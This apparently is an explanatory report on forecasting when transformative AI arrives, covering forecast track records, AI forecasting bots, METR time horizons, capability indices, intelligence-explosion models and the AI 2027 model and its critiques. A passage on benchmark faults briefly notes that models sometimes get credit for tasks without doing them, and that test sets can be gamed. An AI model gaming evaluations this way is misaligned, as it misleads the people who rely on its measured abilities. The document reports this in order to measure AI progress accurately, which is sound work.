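| Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
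| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some of these forecasts were easier than they look, because a new OpenAI model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey. Revenue was harder to forecast. The survey's starting figure was a few months old, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion.

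*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with events over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company heads were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

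Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected models to complete tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. Models did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd also cites the December 2024 round of Grace's survey, which AI Impacts has since put online. The median forecast in that round was that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or something similar in about 2054, a few years later than in the 2023 round. OpenAI disclosed its Navier–Stokes proof less than two years after the survey.

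Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, but his hedge was reasonable and would have looked wise if progress had slowed. For the same reason, the company heads' good results are weaker evidence of skill than they seem. People who always predict fast progress will do well whenever progress is fast, whether or not they could have spotted a slowdown.

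Forecasts look worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions. Five had come due by September 2026, and one, about the mathematics gold medal, had come true. Three of the four misses came from company heads, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and the tally counts a prediction that comes true a few months late the same as one that never does. Todd's rule of thumb allows for lateness, which probably explains much of the difference.

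### Whether the two errors concern different things

Early AI forecasts gave dates that were too soon, and most of the recent ones gave dates that were too late. This may be because people underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how much it will change society.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) offers some support. On the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. But the number of papers doesn't measure social change, and the computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly don't run AI. On economic questions, such as the market value of technology companies, the overestimate was too small to distinguish from no bias.

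Other evidence is mixed. The 2025 volunteers overestimated public concern about technology, and the failed predictions in the AI Forecast Ledger include that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But forecasters have repeatedly underestimated revenue, which depends on people finding AI worth paying for. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.

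The older predictions are a bigger problem for this explanation. Most of them predicted machines with human abilities, so they were also about capability, but they were too early, while recent capability forecasts have been too late. Alexander's idea explains both errors more easily. If people always say that a hard thing is a fixed number of years away, they will be too early when progress is slow and too late when it is fast. This is still a guess, but it fits the data better than a general bias towards hype or caution. A planner could reasonably move recent forecasts of AI capabilities somewhat earlier, but the record gives no similar reason to move forecasts of job losses.

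### From next year to 2050

The 2022 tournament partly tested whether the people who forecast next year's events best can also be trusted about 2050, because the same people answered short-range questions and estimated long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between their short-range accuracy and their estimates of those risks. A planner therefore can't use short-range accuracy to decide which long-run view to adopt.

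People with very different long-range views can expect the same things next year. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree largely about how much benchmark scores reveal about real-world ability, and predicting next year's scores accurately can't settle that disagreement. Among the 2025 volunteers, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

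Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as the time to resolution grew, but he only compared periods of under a year with periods of about two years. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) describes another way to narrow the gap, which is to replace one vague long-range question with several overlapping ones that have clear answers. This takes more work, and somebody still has to judge whether the smaller questions together cover the large one.

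### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now do much of this short-range forecasting. Metaculus regularly compares a team of its ten best forecasting bots with ten professional human forecasters, also working as a team. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the humans won. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 on 99 shared questions in spring 2026, and −0.26 that summer (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. Individual professionals kept a larger advantage, and four of the ten still beat every bot in the summer.

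In July 2026, a second comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, also found that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, although the institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. This milestone also came sooner than some people expected. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, Nate Silver had predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two.

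The Metaculus questions all resolve within months. Typical ones are about how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI will file to sell shares. The bots seem to underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters do. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI disclosed its model's Navier–Stokes proof in September. Alexander says that both kinds of forecaster have underestimated AI every year, which suggests that this miss was not just bad luck. Metaculus prompts its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice on most subjects, but it would bias forecasts of a fast-changing field.

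AI forecasters are still useful to planners, who can cheaply ask them hundreds of narrow questions every week, such as where a benchmark score or an unemployment rate will be in six months. They may eventually help with conditional questions too, such as how a policy would change employment if AI reached a given level, but they did markedly worse on these in tests about a year ago. Adding more bots doesn't make up for inaccurate ones. In the summer comparison, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far behind the team of ten.

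## Extending the trend in what AI can do

In the 2022 tournament, a formula that extended the current trend was at least as accurate as the median of all the participants. One way to forecast when transformative AI will arrive is therefore to measure what AI can do and extend the trend, rather than rely on opinion. People most often extend METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

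### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. The easiest, such as picking which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing share trades by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

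The researchers then timed skilled people, who averaged about five years' experience, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it successfully. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

Each model attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so for each model the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve:

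p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are chosen to make the curve best fit the model's results. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever β is. So h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would complete 36% of 54-hour tasks and 12% of 270-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be about eight minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

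People often misread time horizons, which measure tasks by how long humans take to complete them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an AI with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The AI's chance of success also varies from task to task, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

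### The readings so far

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| March 2025 | Best model at the time | about 1 hour |
| April 2025 | o3 | 110 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours |

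Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025. Growth has sped up since. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. As a rough check, going from one hour to 27 hours takes 4.8 doublings, which over 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months.

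The rows aren't strictly comparable, because METR has changed its tasks as models became too capable for them. Its older tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November reading of 27 hours, or about three and a half working days, comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Some news reports rounded it up to a working week.

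Harder tasks create a new problem because hardly anyone has timed people on them. When METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the November set are also estimates. Estimates are hard to avoid because timing people on long tasks is expensive. Timing three people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take about 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of one person's work.

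Readings near the top of a scale can be confusing, as Cotra's forecast shows. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after the reading for Opus 4.6, she thought that was much too low. The November figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though the tasks had changed by then.

### Carrying the line forward

We can extend the trend by dividing the target horizon by the current one and counting the doublings in that ratio. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times the current 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings (log₂ 6.2). At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 9.5 months. The table gives the same calculation for a working year of 2,000 hours and for 80% success, assuming that today's 80% horizon is a fifth of 27 hours, or 5.4 hours.

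| Target | Doublings | If they take 3.6 months | If they take 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| One year, 50% success | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| One month, 80% success | 5.0 | 18 months (spring 2028) | 35 months (autumn 2029) |
| One year, 80% success | 8.5 | 31 months (mid-2029) | 60 months (late 2031) |

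Kwa and colleagues did this calculation in 2025 and expected AI to reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the current pace, AI would get there most of a year before mid-2028.

Mistakes about the current horizon change the forecast date only a little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the current pace. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28–47%, or about two months of progress at most.

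Mistakes about the doubling time matter more. Using seven months instead of 3.6 delays the projected date of a one-year horizon by 21 months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, so the past trend seems reliable. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR happened to use more skilled people on the harder tasks. If METR did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true trend would be faster.

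### What the dates leave open

Nobody knows which horizon would make AI transformative. A month and a year are round numbers, and the data show no threshold at either. Many jobs, such as answering customers' calls, have no month-long tasks, while a research programme can last for years. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect a late arrival should reconsider once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. At the current pace, AI would be able to complete a two-week project of 80 hours, with a 50% success rate, in less than six months from now.

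The right success rate depends on the consequences of a failure. If a computer can check the result, someone can rerun a model that fails half the time until it succeeds. If a person has to check each result, or a failure does harm, a 50% success rate may be useless and even 80% may be too low. Requiring 80% instead of 50% makes each date eight months later at the fast pace and 16 months later at the slow one.

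METR's human times also come from people who are new to the task. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with maintainers on a few repairs to METR's own software and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The models' results fitted the contractors' times. If that ratio applied generally, a 27-hour task would take an employee who knows the system 1.5 to 5.4 hours, and AI would be further from replacing that employee than the headline figure suggests.

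The trend may also slow down or speed up. METR compared several curves on the data up to March 2025 and found that steady doubling fitted far better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. It rejected a curve that levels off because there was no sign of a slowdown, but the early part of such a curve looks like steady doubling, so a good fit doesn't show whether a ceiling exists. The trend could steepen if AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027 after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate.

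Even if time horizons grow at a steady rate, AI progress might not be steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take people with how hard 26 AI models found them. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have come from models passing quickly through this range. Today's models are well past it, but nobody has enough data to know whether difficulty also rises unusually slowly or quickly with task length somewhere above 27 hours.

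### Work without a checkable answer

The biggest doubt about these dates is whether tasks that a computer can grade are representative of other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, but the time horizons were very different. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

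Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But they improved about as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones, which suggests that messiness delays when models can do a task but doesn't stop progress. Even the messy tasks were scored automatically. In later work, METR found that scores dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

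Other evidence suggests that AI is improving faster at work that can be checked. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and so works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A fourth measure, which doesn't let models use outside tools, showed no speed-up, but it had too little early data to rule one out.

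METR's November results show the same contrast. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested. On designing new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the models' work useful, though the models had improved. Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar", according to Newsroom America. A few tasks with such coarse ratings can't yield a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the models couldn't yet automate the work.

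Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmark and real-world time horizons using data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times the real-world figure at OpenAI and 41 times the figure at Google. Faisal gives the real-world figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

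Naam converted his benchmark estimates from scores on a general index of benchmarks instead of using METR's measurements, and this may exaggerate the gap. But a large gap remains with METR's own measurement. A fifth of 27 hours is 5.4 hours, which is still 20 times the OpenAI figure and 36 times the Google one. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible, which would lower anyone's success rate.

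If real-world horizons were doubling as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would delay every date in the table by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October, so the delay could be considerably longer. The dates in the table apply best to software work with checkable answers and are probably too early for most other work.

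### One scale for many benchmarks

METR's measure depends on one organisation's tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* instead combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best fit all the scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score roughly 50%. The method resembles METR's, but it estimates difficulty from models' scores rather than from how long people take.

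The index can compare models across the whole period even if no single benchmark lasts that long. For example, it can compare an old model with a new one if an intermediate model took the same easy test as the old one and the same hard test as the new one. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a recent change that gives better estimates of the uncertainty in each score.

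The record score in November 2026 was 174, by Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this is higher than an extrapolation of the trend before GPT-6 Astra. Small differences in score mean little, since Fable 5.1 had 164 in one Epoch publication and 166 in another. Epoch presumably re-estimates the scores as new results come in.

An overall score also hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167 in that field.

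The index's numbers have no natural unit, so nobody can say what a model scoring 174 can do that one scoring 166 can't. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this is true of every measure of AI capability. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but a rise of eight points on the index might be a big improvement at one level and a small one at another. The index can show which model is better, but claims that progress is accelerating also require equal point gains to be equal improvements, and nobody has shown that they are.

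Different measures can also give different results on whether progress is accelerating. Data that OpenAI recently published on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, broke from their earlier trend, but Epoch's index and a similar one called MCI did not. METR suggests this is because models differ in how well they use the extra text they produce while working on an answer. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), this is only a hypothesis, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

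### How benchmarks fail

Any index inherits the faults of the benchmarks in it, of which saturation is the most familiar. In six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty, so that setting can no longer measure much further progress. Benchmarks saturate especially fast when designers choose questions because current models get them wrong, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam. Scores on such a test start unnaturally low, which exaggerates both the models' initial weakness and their later improvement.

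Another problem is that models learn from enormous amounts of internet text, which may include a benchmark's questions and solutions. A high score may then show only that the model has memorized the answers. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have documented such leaks in widely used benchmarks. They recommend tests that evaluators keep secret, replace every month or generate afresh each time.

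Keeping the tasks secret doesn't stop a company from training on similar ones, however. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of METR's set had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. The set has since grown to about 230 tasks (METR, 2026), but they fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. Models also sometimes get credit for a task without doing it. METR searches for such cases, and several people review each suspicious run.

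A benchmark can also be bad, or measure something other than what people think. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Epoch AI had begun auditing benchmarks. Later that month, Epoch published reviews of eight benchmarks. One passed, three were flawed, and four had too little public information for a verdict. People can also read too much into a sound benchmark. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's chart to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the world's office workforce, even though the chart is about software tasks.

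### Unsolved problems and reliability

Unsolved problems in mathematics avoid several of these faults. Their answers can't leak because nobody has them. OpenAI's model, for example, can't have produced its Navier–Stokes proof by reproducing a solution posted online. Mathematicians also chose these problems for their importance, long before anyone thought of using them to test AI.

The number of famous math problems AI has solved is a poor basis for extending a trend. The count stays at zero until AI can solve one of them, so it can't show how close AI is to doing so. Mathematics is also the clearest example of work with checkable answers, so even a great proof is little evidence of how soon AI could run a hospital ward.

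A model that solves a very hard problem may still be unreliable on easier ones. Kwa and colleagues concluded in 2025, from the gap between 50% and 80% horizons, that models which sometimes succeeded at difficult tasks still couldn't be relied on for tasks of moderate length.

Occasional mistakes on easy steps add up. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time and can't correct itself would complete a job of 20 independent steps only 54% of the time. Real systems can often catch and fix their mistakes, so this calculation is pessimistic. Unreliability also matters much more for some routes to transformative AI than for others. A system that mishandles one patient's prescription in a hundred can't safely replace a pharmacist, but one that solves only one research problem in a hundred could still change the world, provided that someone can recognise the success.

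## Modelling what drives AI progress

Extending a trend assumes that whatever has driven it will keep growing at the same pace. But AI companies might run short of chips or money, or AI might do so much of the research that progress speeds up. Some forecasters therefore model the causes of progress, mainly compute, algorithms and research labour, and estimate a date from how fast they expect each to grow.

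### Biological anchors

The simplest models estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI and project when companies will be able to afford that much. The idea is decades old. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second, and in 1988 he predicted AGI in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

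Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy was the most influential version. Nobody knew how much compute transformative AI would need, so she based her guesses on biology. One started from the computing capacity of a human brain, and another from all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted and combined these guesses, then projected how much companies would spend, how much compute a dollar would buy and how quickly algorithms would improve. Together these projections give "effective compute", which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

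Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to one input. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, and she said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

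The gap to close was a factor of about a trillion. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year in less than 12. Cotra's date was later because she expected growth in spending to slow. The biological comparisons attracted much of the criticism, but Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy at the time, set aside the question of how much compute AGI would need. He asked what chance someone should give AGI if they knew only how long people had been trying and how often comparable research goals, such as ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures, had succeeded. Suppose that, based on that record, the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300. Each year of failure lowers the estimate slightly, so after 64 years, from the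 field's founding in 1956 to 2020, it is 1 in 364. The chance of success by 2036 is then about 4%. Davidson also tried measuring effort by the number of researchers or the amount of compute, which have grown much faster than the number of years, and his central estimates were 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100. These estimates were only a starting point, because the method ignores how well AI works, and they should carry little weight after the progress since 2021.

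### When AI speeds up AI research

Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop to Cotra's approach, in which better AI can do more of the research that improves AI. He divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later reran the model with measured growth rates and got 2030, so correcting the inputs moved the date further than adding the loop had.

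New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger. Forecasters express this as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort per month is proportional to software efficiency. By the definition of r, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But twice as much effort is now available each month, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

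2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The factor is 0.79 if r is 1.5, so each doubling is faster than the last, and 1.35 if r is 0.7, so each doubling is slower. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 9.5 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Third doubling | 7.6 months | 12 months | 22 months |
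| Fifth doubling | 4.8 months | 12 months | 39 months |
| Ten doublings in total (about 1,000-fold) | 4.4 years | 10 years | 53 years |

When r is above 1, people call the result a software intelligence explosion. Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within five years at r = 1.5. That is impossible, so physical limits or a shortage of good ideas must eventually lower r. When r is below 1, software still improves, and a growing supply of chips would add to that progress.

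### What the evidence on r can settle

The available estimates don't show which column is right. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* includes estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are very wide and include values below 1. The underlying data are also poor, because nobody has good measures of research input or the resulting efficiency.

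Forecasters fill the gaps with judgement. One reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* objected that half the inputs to one of its main estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that a formal presentation makes such guesses look like evidence. That seems fair, but the guesses are still more useful written down, because others can then replace them.

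Past data may also overstate r, because some algorithms help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If past gains came partly from growth in compute, some of them would stop if only software improved. Davidson thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, during which their compute changes little, and he asks them to publish the data.

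The strongest reason to doubt an explosion is that researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If a team spends half its time thinking and writing code and the other half waiting for experiments to finish, AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would only double the team's pace. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that a model whose only input is research labour will overstate the case for an explosion if better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute that experiments need.

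One reply is that AI with good judgement could choose more informative experiments, and companies with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs fewer of them. Another is that more efficient software lets a company run more experiments of a given size on the same chips, though this helps much less if the experiments that matter have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's study of Anthropic found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns so far. But a shortage of experiments would limit progress most once AI labour is nearly free, so its absence today only weakly supports the case for an explosion.

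### AI 2027 and its critics

The AI Futures Project has built the most detailed models of this kind and revises them often. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The team based the timing on a model of when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", meaning AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

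The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80% success, then about 15 minutes, until it reached a threshold. Eli Lifland set the threshold at ten years, and a colleague set it at six weeks. The model then moved the date earlier to account for AI speeding up research along the way. The forecasters gave a 40–45% probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

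titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, focused on this curve. The author, a computational physicist, pointed out that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, all the doublings together take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches infinity in under four years, no matter where it starts or what threshold the forecaster chooses. A Reddit user tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

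titotal also showed how little the data could support. METR had 11 data points at the time, and the model had at least six adjustable numbers. Two curves with three numbers each fitted the points equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other reached only a few months. Running the model backwards gave another warning. It implied that AI research had sped up by about two-thirds since 2022, when one of the forecasters had put AI's contribution at 3–30%.

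*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes several errors. A bug in the code explained most of the trouble with running the model backwards, and fixing it moved the median nine months later. Addressing all the problems that titotal and another critic found moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

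However, they kept the superexponential curve and decided they should have given it more weight. They argued that AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so doublings must get faster at some point. This is reasonable for very long horizons, but it doesn't show that the speed-up begins at horizons of hours or days, or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the forecast date depends on both.

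titotal advised people to avoid precise forecasts and make plans that would work across a wide range of dates. The team agreed about the plans but replied that nobody can avoid forecasting altogether. Someone who starts a law degree while ignoring AGI has in effect assumed that it is far away. A planner can accept both points by using the model's spread of dates and ignoring its median, since a few fixes moved that by more than two years. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to test influential models as thoroughly as experts test climate models. In this case a physicist did it in his spare time, and the team paid him $500.

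### Later, then earlier again

In December 2025 the team replaced the model. The new one still extends METR's trend to estimate when an "automated coder" will arrive, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. It then estimates how long AI will take to match the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Finally, it simulates how quickly AI improves once people no longer contribute. Growth in compute and staff feeds into each stage.

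With the middle value for every input, the date of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The team broke down the five years as follows:

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about how time horizons grow | about 1 year later |
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | about 2 years later |
| The leading company's compute and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year later |
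| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | about 1 year later |

Most of the delay came from better modelling rather than new evidence about AI. For example, the team hadn't realised that the old model assumed software gets no harder to improve as it advances. In the new model's middle case, improvements in research taste alone didn't produce an explosion, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the last. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.

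Early results seemed to support the later dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. According to an exchange on Second Thoughts, the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the speed-up from AI itself was only 17% of what the team had predicted for that point.

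In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the median forecasts for an automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had new METR data and now thought that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Nobody can measure this threshold, and lowering it removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace, which is perhaps a third of his shift.

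In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also acknowledged that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In August they added two other ways to set the requirement, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives those companies' software engineers. Their forecast dates became slightly earlier.

METR attributed most of the twofold speed-up at Anthropic to AI, and in November Lifland and colleagues converted its estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%. The largest reason for the later dates in December 2025 had been a weaker predicted effect of AI on research. If METR is right, that effect had become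 much stronger than the new model predicted, and was five months ahead of even the AI 2027 scenario.

The team's 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher assumes that companies and governments don't deliberately slow development. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is much closer to transformative AI, will exist before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

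| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of labour uplift, how much more work they get done with AI | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

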